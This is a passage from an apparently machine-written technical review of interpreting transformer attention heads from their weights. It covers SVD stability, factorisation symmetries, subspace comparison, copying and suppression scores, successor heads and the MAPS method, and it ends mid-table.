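$$u_1' = \cos\theta\, u_1 + \sin\theta\, u_2, \qquad u_2' = -\sin\theta\, u_1 + \cos\theta\, u_2,$$

with the same formulas for $v_1'$ and $v_2'$. Every angle gives a valid SVD. If $u_1$ has a list about fire and $u_2$ a list about cricket, a rotation by 45 degrees gives two directions that each mix fire with cricket, and nothing in the matrix favours one version over the other. The plane that the two read directions span is still well defined, as are the plane of the write directions and the map from one plane to the other.

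Exact ties hardly ever occur in trained weights, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. For a symmetric two-by-two matrix with diagonal entries $a > b$ and off-diagonal entries $e$, the singular vectors lie at an angle $\theta$ to the axes, where $\tan 2\theta = 2e/(a-b)$ (assuming both eigenvalues are positive). Take two matrices whose singular vectors start out along the axes, and change each by the same small amount:

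$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.01\\ 0.01 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.01\\ 0.01 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The same change turns the singular vectors by about 32 degrees in the first matrix and about 0.6 degrees in the second, where the gap between the singular values is a hundred times larger.

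The Davis–Kahan theorem makes this general. If $E$ is the change to a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, then the angle $\theta_j$ by which the $j$-th eigenvector turns satisfies

$$\sin\theta_j \le \frac{2\,\|E\|}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\ \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}.$$

Here $\|E\|$ is the largest change in output for an input of length one. The possible rotation grows with the size of the change and shrinks with the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) gives this version, which needs only the gaps between the original matrix's eigenvalues. For the matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1, the bound allows a rotation of up to 1.1 degrees, about twice the actual one. For the other matrix, the right-hand side is 2, so the bound excludes no rotation, since a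 sine never exceeds 1.

Wedin extended the theorem to singular vectors in 1972, and his version also covers groups of them. Let $U_s$ hold the first $s$ write directions as columns, and let a tilde mark the same thing after the change. *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) gives the bound in a compact form:

$$\|\tilde U_s \tilde U_s^T - U_s U_s^T\| \;\le\; \frac{C\,\|E\|}{\sigma_s - \sigma_{s+1}},$$

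where $C$ is a constant, and the read directions obey the same bound. Only the gap after the $s$-th singular value matters. The first ten vectors can therefore be unstable one by one while their joint span barely moves. The bound allows for the worst possible $E$, and *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (2013) shows that it can be improved significantly when the matrix has low rank and the noise is random.

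A commenter on Millidge and Black's post raised this problem. The plotted singular values of one OV matrix all seemed to be about 10 or about 0, which would make the individual vectors and their token lists nearly arbitrary. One author agreed with the mathematics but replied that the plot was misleading, because the drop to zero after the 64th value had compressed the rest of the scale. When replotted, the first 64 values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and the author didn't think any neighbouring values were close enough for their vectors to mix much.

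A rough calculation mostly supports the reply. If the values fall from 10 to 0.6 by about 4 per cent at each step, turning two neighbouring directions by 32 degrees would take a change of about 0.4 for the top pair and 0.03 for the bottom pair. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are far smaller than either. Changes from further training or compression of the weights might well reach 0.03, though, so the last few directions of a head are less reliable than the first few. The span of all 64 is much more stable, because the last value is about 0.6 above zero, some twenty times the gap between the last two values.

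A program that decomposes the full $1024 \times 1024$ product also returns 960 vectors with singular value zero, apart from rounding. These vectors are completely arbitrary, because any orthonormal basis of the space that the head ignores would do equally well. A token list for one of them therefore gives no information about the head.

The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, a tool for extracting singular vectors, warns that numerical instability makes the results inconsistent across devices. If the singular values are spaced as in the replotted graph, sign flips seem a more likely cause than mixing. A sign flip would still show completely different words to someone who looks only at the top of each list.

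### One head, many factorisations

Several pairs of factors can have the same product. For any invertible matrix $S$ with as many rows and columns as the head dimension,

$$(W_O S^{-1})(S W_V) = W_O W_V,$$

so a model with the factors $W_O S^{-1}$ and $S W_V$ gives exactly the same outputs. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the parameters that this leaves without an effect of their own. A head in GPT-2 medium has $64^2 = 4{,}096$ of them, out of the 131,072 numbers in $W_O$ and $W_V$ together.

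The SVD of $W_V$ alone is therefore not meaningful. As long as the rows of $W_V$ are linearly independent, one can choose $S$ so that the rows of $S W_V$ are perpendicular and have length one. All 64 singular values are then equal to 1, and the read directions can be any orthonormal basis of the space that the rows span. A different $S$ gives a different spectrum and can put any direction in that space at the top. The space itself doesn't change, and neither does the space that the columns of $W_O$ span. The SVD of the product avoids the problem because $S$ cancels before the decomposition starts. (If $S$ is a pure rotation, $W_V$ keeps its singular values and read directions. The harm comes from stretching.)

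Training doesn't settle on a natural choice of $S$ either. Morrow trained a small model on Shakespeare with the standard AdamW optimiser and found that training changed the balance between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which have the same kind of freedom. Resetting the two matrices every 200 steps to a form that splits the singular values of their product evenly left the overall loss unchanged. The spectrum of a single factor therefore depends partly on the path the optimiser took.

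In practice, paired factors are often similar in overall size. In eight public models, scale factors of only 0.84 to 1.08 were needed to balance them (Kim, 2026, *Same Function, Different Gradients*). But you can't tell from one scale factor per pair whether a matrix is stretched more in some directions than in others. Kim also points out that some compression methods move scale from one matrix into its partner, so two releases of the same model can have different factors.

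Kim's main experiments concern gradients, not singular values, but they show what can happen when a measurement depends on the factorisation. In one classifier, rescaling the query and key matrices left every prediction the same but changed which heads a gradient-based score marked as unimportant. The two lists of 22 heads differed in four places. Removing the listed heads left one version with an accuracy of 94.84 per cent and the other with 50.92 per cent. Kim proposes checking any such measurement by rewriting the model with different factors, confirming that the outputs are the same, and measuring again. The same check would show that an SVD of $W_V$ depends on the factorisation.

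### How newer architectures restrict the freedom

Rotary position embeddings reduce the freedom in the query and key matrices. They group the head's internal coordinates into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The score becomes $x_i^T W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j$, where $R_{j-i}$ contains all the rotations. Replacing $W_Q$ by $S W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(S^{-1})^T W_K$ now preserves the scores only if the inserted matrices cancel across $R_{j-i}$ at every distance. That leaves one scale and one rotation for each pair of coordinates. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that for almost all weights no further freedom remains within a head. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom because no rotation comes between them.

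Rotary embeddings make $W_Q$ more informative on its own. Each pair of rotated coordinates corresponds to two rows of $W_Q$. Scaling or rotating these rows together doesn't change the read directions of this two-row block, so its SVD is meaningful apart from the overall scale. The SVD of the whole $W_Q$ is still not meaningful, because the scale of each block relative to the others is arbitrary. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ doesn't depend on these choices, but it gives the scores only for a query and key at distance zero.

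Shared key and value matrices remove freedom in another way. If several heads use the same $W_V$, a change from $W_V$ to $S W_V$ requires the same correction in the output matrix of every head in the group. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that this leaves one free matrix per group for the values and one for the keys, provided that the matrices have full rank and the heads have distinct QK matrices. For a layer with 32 heads of dimension 128, as in Muse Glimmer, the free numbers add up as follows:

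| Design | Free numbers, value and output | Free numbers, query and key |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads, no rotary embedding | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| Separate heads, rotary embedding | 524,288 | 4,096 |
| Two shared groups, no rotary embedding | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Two shared groups, rotary embedding | 32,768 | 256 |

Even in the last row, each $W_V$ can absorb any invertible matrix, so its own SVD is arbitrary. But because the heads in a group share $W_V$, stacking their output matrices vertically and multiplying the stack by $W_V$ cancels the free matrix. The SVD of this product gives read directions for the group as a whole.

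### Rescaling neurons in a gated MLP

A gated MLP applies no nonlinear function to the output of $W_{up}$ before multiplying it by the gate's output. Multiplying a neuron's row of $W_{up}$ by any nonzero $c$ and dividing its column of $W_{down}$ by $c$ therefore leaves the layer's function unchanged, as Kim notes for positive $c$. But this rescaling changes the SVDs of both matrices.

Suppose two neurons have the rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ in $W_{up}$. Both rows have length one, and they lie 53 degrees apart. The top read direction is halfway between them, 27 degrees from the first. Multiplying the first row by 3 moves the top read direction to 3 degrees from that row. Multiplying the second row by 3 instead moves it to 50 degrees, close to the second row. A large enough factor can bring the top read direction as close as desired to any chosen neuron's row. The model's outputs don't change,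 because the neuron's column in $W_{down}$ is divided by the same factor. As a result, the neuron mostly drops out of the leading terms of $W_{down}$.

The MLPs in GPT-2 don't have this scaling problem. Their nonlinear function acts directly on the output of $W_{in}$ and doesn't simply pass a scale factor through. One can reorder the neurons, but that doesn't change the singular values or the residual stream directions. Results from GPT-2's MLPs therefore don't carry over directly to current models, where the analyst has to fix the scale first. Giving each neuron's row in $W_{up}$ and column in $W_{down}$ the same length is a reasonable convention, but another would give different singular vectors.

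A gated MLP doesn't allow arbitrary mixing of neurons, though. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that a rotation inserted before $W_{down}$ can't be fully absorbed into the weights, unlike a rotation between a head's value and output matrices.

### Coordinates of the residual stream

The rotation of the residual stream that Elhage and colleagues describe is also harmless to the SVD. If $T$ is the rotation, an OV matrix $M$ becomes $T M T^T$, which has the same singular values as $M$ and singular vectors $T u_i$ and $T v_i$. The rows of the unembedding rotate too, so each token's score stays the same. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) recommends reporting only quantities that these rotations don't change, such as lengths, cosines and the angles between subspaces.

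This freedom does not extend to other linear changes of coordinates, because normalisation divides by the length of the residual stream vector, and only rotations and reflections preserve every length. Normalisation therefore partly justifies the ordinary dot product, which the SVD relies on. Park and colleagues objected to this dot product by considering only the output probabilities, which allow many more changes of coordinates.

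Folding in the gains of the normalisation does change the answer, because it replaces $M$ with $M\Gamma$. For the two-by-two example from the start, with gains of 1 and 0.5,

$$M\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 4 & 2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values fall from 6.71 and 2.24 to 5.42 and 1.38. The top read direction turns by about 22 degrees. The top write direction turns by about 12 degrees, even though the gains act only on the input.

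The decompositions with and without the gains folded in are both correct, but they describe inputs in different coordinates. Folding the gains in is the better default for comparing layers, because each layer has its own gains and the unfolded read directions aren't in common coordinates. Making the same choice across the results being compared matters most. According to TransformerLens, its default settings don't reproduce Millidge and Black's results very well. The library folds the gains into the weights by default, which may explain part of the difference.

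### Comparing subspaces

If only the span of a head's directions is stable, one can compare the spans directly. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, do this for pairs of heads. They take the 64-dimensional space that an earlier head can write to and the 64-dimensional space that a later head's query, key or value matrix reads from, and measure the overlap:

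1. Find an orthonormal basis for each space and put the vectors into the columns of $U$ and $U'$.
2. Compute the singular values of $U^T U'$. They are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{64}$, where $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between a vector in one space and a vector in the other, $\theta_2$ is the smallest angle in what remains, and so on.
3. Add up the squared cosines. The sum is the projection kernel, $\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i = \|U^T U'\|_F^2$.

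The result is 0 if the spaces are perpendicular and 64 if they are identical. It is 10 if they share a 10-dimensional subspace and are otherwise perpendicular. It does not depend on the signs of the singular vectors, mixing among those with near-equal singular values, or the choice of $S$. For two random 64-dimensional spaces in GPT-2 small, which has $d = 768$, the average is $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$, and the standard deviation is only about 0.1 by the formula of Yamagiwa and colleagues.

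Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the kernel with the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which divides the size of the product of two heads' matrices by the product of the matrices' sizes. The composition score gives more weight to directions with large singular values, and it changes substantially when TransformerLens preprocesses the weights. The test task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that was not repeated. Earlier work had identified heads in GPT-2 small that matter for this task, and Yamagiwa and colleagues counted 36 of the 144 heads as relevant. They ranked 9,504 pairs of heads by each measure and scored how well the top of the ranking picked out the relevant heads, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

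| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 |

These scores are averages over the query, key and value connections. The kernel is clearly better than the composition score, but the kernel's own results are modest. A quarter of GPT-2 small's heads count as relevant, so a random ranking should score roughly 0.25 on that model. The kernel reached only 0.289 on the model's value connections, while two other similarity measures exceeded 0.4. Measures also get credit only for finding heads that matter in one task.

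The kernel led to one new finding, about head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. The head overlapped strongly with many earlier and later heads, and it attends almost entirely to the current token. It might relay information between layers, although the residual stream already does that.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also list tokens for a whole subspace. They centre each token's unembedding row, scale it to length one, and rank the tokens by how much of that length lies inside the subspace. The list doesn't depend on a choice of sign or axes, but it can combine as many topics as the head has dimensions. The list for one head in layer 10 contained many political words, but it wasn't clear that the head makes such words more likely in the output.

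Using only subspaces loses information, because a very weak direction in a head counts as much as its strongest one. The method also works less well with shared key and value matrices, because heads that share a matrix have identical subspaces, which produces many tied scores. The kernel also depends on the choice of coordinates, because folding in the gains changes the angles.

### Rotated controls and varimax

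Random matrices provide a baseline because their singular values and vectors reflect no learned structure. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the spectra of trained transformers with the predictions of random matrix theory and finds clear departures among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. The corresponding singular vectors overlap considerably with the main directions of variation in the activations. This is evidence that training shaped those parts of the matrix, but it doesn't show that each vector is a separate concept.

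A stricter control keeps the subspace but changes the axes. It multiplies the matrix $U$, whose columns are the first $k$ write directions, by a random $k \times k$ rotation $R$, then translates the columns of $UR$ into tokens. These columns span the same space as the original directions. If their token lists are as readable as the originals, the topics come from the subspace, and the SVD's choice of axes doesn't make the lists more readable. Researchers have run this kind of control on query-key matrices in Pythia.

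Instead of a random rotation, one can look for the rotation that gives the clearest lists. Varimax, a criterion from factor analysis, prefers axes on which a few entries are large and the rest are close to zero. With the token scores $L = W_U U R$ and a vocabulary of $p$ tokens, it chooses $R$ to maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[\frac1p\sum_{t} L_{tj}^4 - \Big(\frac1p\sum_{t} L_{tj}^2\Big)^2\right].$$

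The rotation has a price. If $\Sigma$ is the diagonal matrix of the first $k$ singular values and $V$ holds the matching read directions, then

$$U \Sigma V^T = (UR)\,(R^T \Sigma R)\,(VR)^T .$$

The matrix in the middle is usually no longer diagonal, so an input along one new read direction produces output along several new write directions. When the singular values are nearly equal, the middle matrix stays almost diagonal, and varimax selects a basis that the SVD barely determined. But a criterion that searches for short, distinctive lists tends to find them, so readable lists are weaker evidence here than they would be from a plain SVD. A fair comparison would run the same search on random subspaces of the same dimension.

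## What do eigenvalues and token-to-token tables reveal about a head?

A token list describes one direction at a time. To find out what a head does to a particular token, one can put the embedding on one side of its OV matrix and the unembedding on the other:

$$C = W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E .$$

Here $W_E$ has one column $e_s$ for each token $s$. The resulting table has a column for every token the head might attend to and a row for every token whose logit it might change. The entry $C_{ts}$ is the amount that full attention to $s$ adds to the logit of $t$, ignoring normalisation. If $s$ gets only a third of the attention, the head adds a third of that amount. The entries are calculated as if the residual stream at $s$ still contained just the token's embedding, and they leave out anything later layers do with the head's output.

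With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries, and with Muse Glimmer's vocabulary it would have about 41 billion. Most of these entries are redundant, because the rank of the table is at most the head dimension. If the head dimension is 64, the product of two thin matrices with 3.2 million numbers each reproduces the 2.5 billion entries exactly. A computer can produce any single column instantly, but the full table is too large for a person to read.

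Elhage and colleagues therefore searched for the largest entries, and most of what they found in a one-layer model was copying. They also found a systematic error. A head that has learned to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The column for "keep" has high entries for both "mind" and "bay", and the head adds that same column wherever it attends to "keep", whether the current token is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues warn against reading much into an entry near zero, since another head may attend to the same token and produce the effect instead.

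### A copying score from eigenvalues

Copying maps a vector to itself, so eigenvalues are a natural way to summarise it. Suppose $Cv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda$ positive. The eigenvector $v$ is a weighted set of tokens, and attending to that set raises the logits of the same set in the same proportions. Since $v$ usually has both positive and negative entries, it tends to describe two groups, such as singular and plural words, which each raise their own logits and lower the other group's. The copying score condenses all the eigenvalues into one number:

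$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every eigenvalue is negative. A random matrix has a score close to 0 because its eigenvalues are as likely to be negative as positive. Many are complex, but these come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum.

Nobody needs to decompose a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix to get the score, because the shortcut for the eigenvalues of an OV matrix works for the table too. If $ABv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ isn't zero, multiplying both sides by $B$ gives $BA(Bv) = \lambda (Bv)$. The vector $Bv$ can't be zero, because then $ABv$ would be zero too. So $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA$. With $A = W_U W_O$ and $B = W_V W_E$, the small matrix is

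$$BA = W_V\,(W_E W_U)\,W_O ,$$

which is again 64 by 64 for a GPT-2 head. The $d \times d$ matrix in brackets is the same for every head, so one computes it once per model. It is also the reason why the table and the bare OV matrix can have different copying scores. The small matrix for the OV matrix alone, $W_V W_O$, lacks the factor in brackets, which can change the signs of the eigenvalues as well as their sizes.

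This shortcut doesn't work for singular values. The library that Elhage and colleagues wrote for their paper mistakenly applied it to the Frobenius norm, which depends on the singular values. They had to correct a diagram of the composition scores between heads, and the corrected version showed more connections.

In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying according to their OV eigenvalues, which agreed with the large entries in their token-to-token tables. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In a two-layer model, these heads all had strongly positive OV eigenvalues.

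Elhage and colleagues are careful to add that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries of $C$, which are the effects of tokens on their own logits. A positive sum therefore means only that tokens raise their own logits on average, and some tokens can do the opposite even if every single eigenvalue is positive. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

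$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3\\ -2 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so its copying score is 1, the maximum. Yet by its first column, attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1. This happens because the eigenvectors, $(3,2)$ and $(1,1)$, are nearly parallel. The first token is $(3,2) - 2\,(1,1)$, and the table leaves the first part unchanged but doubles the second, which gives $(3,2) - 4\,(1,1) = (-1,-2)$.

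A low score is also hard to interpret. For example, a head that only maps each day of the week to the next has seven nonzero eigenvalues, spaced evenly around a circle in the complex plane. They add up to zero, so the head scores 0, the same as noise. The score detects only one kind of behaviour, and finding any other kind requires examining the entries of the table.

### A head that suppresses what it attends to

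As an alternative, Elhage and colleagues mention checking how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) applied the reverse of this test, which looks for tokens that lower their own logits, to head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had noticed that this head lowers the logit of the correct name in the IOI task, which seemed a strange thing for training to produce.

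In their explanation, earlier layers predict "love" again after "All's fair in love and", only because the word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

The table, which McDougall and colleagues built after passing the embeddings through the first MLP, provides the evidence for the third step. For 84.70 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own entry is among the ten most negative in its column, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected by chance. The head behaved consistently with this on real text: when it attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most 78.24 per cent of the time. A similar table for the QK matrix supports the second step, since for 95.72 per cent of tokens the prediction of a token matches that same token in the context better than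 any other.

To measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues compared two edits. The first replaced everything the head adds directly to the logits with its average. The second kept the part that lowers the attended token's logit, and only for the 5 per cent of attended tokens that the model most expected to come next. The second edit changed the model's predictions 23.1 per cent as much as the first, so the researchers attribute 76.9 per cent of the head's effect to copy suppression.

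This account of a head is unusually complete, but it doesn't come from the weights alone. Choosing the 5 per cent requires the model's running predictions on actual text, and a version that relied more on the weights for the attention step recovered less. McDougall and colleagues also can't say exactly when the head will suppress a token or how strongly. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models.

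Copy suppression also complicates experiments that remove heads. Removing the three heads that copy the correct name in the IOI task caused later heads to make up for part of the loss. Two suppression heads accounted for 39 per cent of this compensation, because they had less copying to suppress.

### Heads that count

Real models also have heads that map each day to the next. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "first" into "second" and "1" into "2". They built the same kind of table, again with the first MLP, and looked up the columns for tokens from eight sequences: numbers, number words, ordinals, days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months and letters. A token passes if its successor has the highest entry in its column among the tokens of the same sequence. A head counts as a successor head if more than half of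 the tokens pass. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

This test is much easier to pass than the one for copy suppression, because "Tuesday" only has to score higher than the six other days. The head might raise the scores of thousands of unrelated words even more. Still, no head would pass for hundreds of tokens in eight sequences by luck.

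The table also shows that successor heads favour later items over earlier ones, an unexpected side effect. In the column for "third", the entry for "seventh" is higher than one would expect from a head that only adds one, and the entries for "first" and "second" are low.

Successor heads do more than count on ordinary text. Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages from the training data of Pythia 1.4B and looked for predictions that got worse without the model's best successor head. Counting accounted for about 38 per cent of the head's improvement to predictions. Other parts came from completing acronyms, where the head attends to "Defense" and helps to predict "OSD", and from predicting a later item that wasn't the immediate successor. Looking up only the columns for numbers and dates would have given a correct but incomplete description of the head.

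*Successor Heads* leaves open whether such heads attend the same way in every model. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, all of which continue sequences correctly 76 to 81 per cent of the time. In the two OLMo models, the best candidates put at least 78 per cent of their attention on the most recent item, as expected. The best candidate in Pythia 1B put 91 per cent on the second most recent item. But this search selected heads by their attention alone, so the Pythia head may not be a successor head, which its OV table would show.

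### Scoring every head for every relation

McDougall and Gould each started with one behaviour, whereas Elhelo and Geva turned the token-to-token table into a general search method called MAPS, which works in two directions.

The first approach starts from a known relation, such as country to capital, and a list of token pairs $(s, t)$ that express it. A head's score is the share of pairs for which $t$'s entry is among the $k$ highest in the column for $s$. For most relations $k$ is 10, or 25 for the Llama models, and for copying it is 1 or 3. A head "implements" a relation if it scores at least 15 per cent. Using the lowest entries instead finds heads that suppress the relation.

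They tested 20 relations on six models: GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama 3.1. The relations covered facts, grammar, translation and simple operations such as taking the first letter of a word. These are the scores of the best head in four of the models:

| Relation | Example | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Bulgaria → Sofia | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
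| Name copying | Walt → Walt | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Adjective to comparative | big → bigger | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Word to first letter | bend → b | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Word to synonym | ill → sick | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Word to homophone | sea → see | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

A threshold of 15 per cent sounds low, so Elhelo and Geva also scored random matrices whose entries had the same average and spread as the real ones. In five of the models, no random matrix passed. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. The random matrices had full rank, unlike real heads, so a control with the same rank and singular values would be more convincing.

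#### Agreement with prompts

Next they ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England", converted each head's output at the last token into vocabulary scores, and computed the same share of pairs from these scores. When they forced each head to attend only to the last token, the two shares had correlations of 0.71 to 0.95 across heads for most relations in Llama 3.1 8B. With attention fixed, the head just applies its OV matrix to the residual stream, so the high correlations mainly show that earlier layers have left the token's embedding recognisable.

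The more informative test leaves the heads' attention unconstrained. The result for country to capital stayed at 0.85, but the result for word to last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. In Pythia 6.9B, the result for copying fell from 0.88 to 0.45. One head in GPT-2 small has a table score of 0.88 for copying names, but it copied only 23 per cent of them on the prompt about a document, compared with 92 per cent on a prompt with examples of names being repeated. The table correctly showed that the head could copy names, but whether it attended to a name depended on the prompt.

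The scores also carried over to words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation was about as high as for single tokens, or higher.

#### Removing the heads

Elhelo and Geva then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero and measured how well the model could still answer questions that need the relation. The results range from near-perfect to none at all:

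| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 6.9B, adjective to comparative | 124 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
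| Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. Removing fewer than 2 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads, chosen without running the model, destroyed most of its ability to name capitals but hardly changed its accuracy on other tasks. The third row is weaker evidence, because removing random heads also halved the accuracy. In the last three rows, the model either normally uses other components for the task, perhaps its MLPs, or compensates for the missing heads. A removal experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

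MAPS also found every head that earlier studies had identified as moving names in the main IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, along with 21 other heads that copy names. Six of the 21 were already known as backups that take over when the main heads are missing, but MAPS missed two other backups.

#### Finding unknown operations

The second direction needs no list of relations. For each head, Elhelo and Geva pick the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix enlarges most and list the top five entries in each token's column. They then ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to describe the pattern or reply that there isn't one.

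GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60 to 96 per cent in middle and upper layers but 20 to 60 per cent in the early and last layers. One head in Pythia maps weeks to months, months to years and years to decades. Another maps "Roosevelt" to 1943 and 1941, and "Napoleon" to 1800.

Five graduate students checked a sample of 272 heads, and in 80 per cent of cases they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In 87 per cent of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If the sample is representative, the true share of readable heads is closer to 50 than to 62 per cent.

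Like token lists, both directions miss operations on idioms and positions. They also find less in early layers. The choice of embedding also matters more than is desirable. Elhelo and Geva passed the embeddings through the first MLP in five models but skipped this step for Llama 3.1 70B because the results were better without it.

### Tables and singular vectors

A table shows which input goes with which output. A single singular term can't, because its table is the product of one list of input scores and one list of output scores, so all its columns are multiples of each other. Suppose that a table has columns for France and Egypt and rows for Paris and Cairo:

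$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first term on the right, which has the larger singular value, amounts to "any country raises any capital". The second adds that Paris belongs to France and Cairo to Egypt. With fifty countries, the matching is spread over many terms, and each term's token lists would look like an odd contrast between two groups of places. Elhelo and Geva make the related objection that Millidge and Black interpreted singular vectors without considering how inputs map to outputs.

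Singular vectors are useful because they are few and sorted by strength. They also include directions that a head writes for later layers to use, which may hardly affect the logits and so barely appear in the table. Many tokens can share a direction, so it can reveal a common cause behind entries that look unrelated. In a successor head's table, for example, 2 → 3, 32 → 33 and "second" → "third" are separate entries. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, on the vectors that the head reads. It found ten directions that roughly correspond to the last digit of a number. Replacing the direction for 5 with the one for 7 in the vector for "fifth" made the head favour "eighth". But these ten directions didn't reproduce the head's preference for later items, which the table shows clearly.

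## Which attention heads write along readable directions?

Some attention heads write along directions whose token lists have an obvious topic, while others, sometimes in the same layer, produce lists that nobody can make sense of. Millidge and Black found both kinds in GPT-2 medium in 2022. Most of their examples come from layer 22, the second-to-last of the model's 24 layers (counting from 0).

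### Layer 22 of GPT-2 medium

Head 10's directions share one broad theme, reading and writing. One direction is about writing, the next two are about recordings, two more cover journals, newspapers and reading, and another is about social media, especially Twitter. Head 15's theme is groups of people, with separate directions for playing, for musicians, theatre and film-makers, and for organisations and teams. Head 8 covers countries, cities and other places, but it also has a direction about computer operating systems.

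The directions in head 3 share no theme, but many are clear individually. Their topics include cold, rain, dogs and other animals, and killing and the undead. In head 2, a few directions relate to punctuation and others are unreadable.

Even in a head with a strong theme, the first direction usually just separates common tokens from rare ones, so the topics start with the second. The two ends of a later direction usually cover different aspects of one subject, such as hearing and listening. In head 3, one direction has fire words at one end and ice words at the other. (Which end counts as positive is arbitrary.) Millidge and Black suggest that opposites can share a direction because they are rarely needed at the same time, so they seldom interfere with each other. Sharing would save space, since the head has only 64 directions. They also suspected that the residual stream contains the same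 opposite pairs, but hadn't tested it.

Millidge and Black counted readable directions for the MLP matrices but judged the heads by eye, estimating that labelling 50 directions in each of the 384 heads would take about 100 hours. Their examples therefore show that GPT-2 medium has readable heads, but not how common they are. They also noticed that a head's directions become unreadable somewhere before the 50th.

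### Five later studies

Later researchers tried the method on other models and often judged the results differently. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) examined three layers of GPT-2 small. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) looked at heads in Llama 2 7B that are active mainly on code or non-English text. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined heads that help a model recall a fact that the prompt contradicts.

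Two studies replaced token lists with other kinds of labels. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) studied the image half of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labelled the strongest directions of every head in Llama 3.2 1B.

| Study | Heads | How they judged the directions | Result |
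|---|---|---|---|
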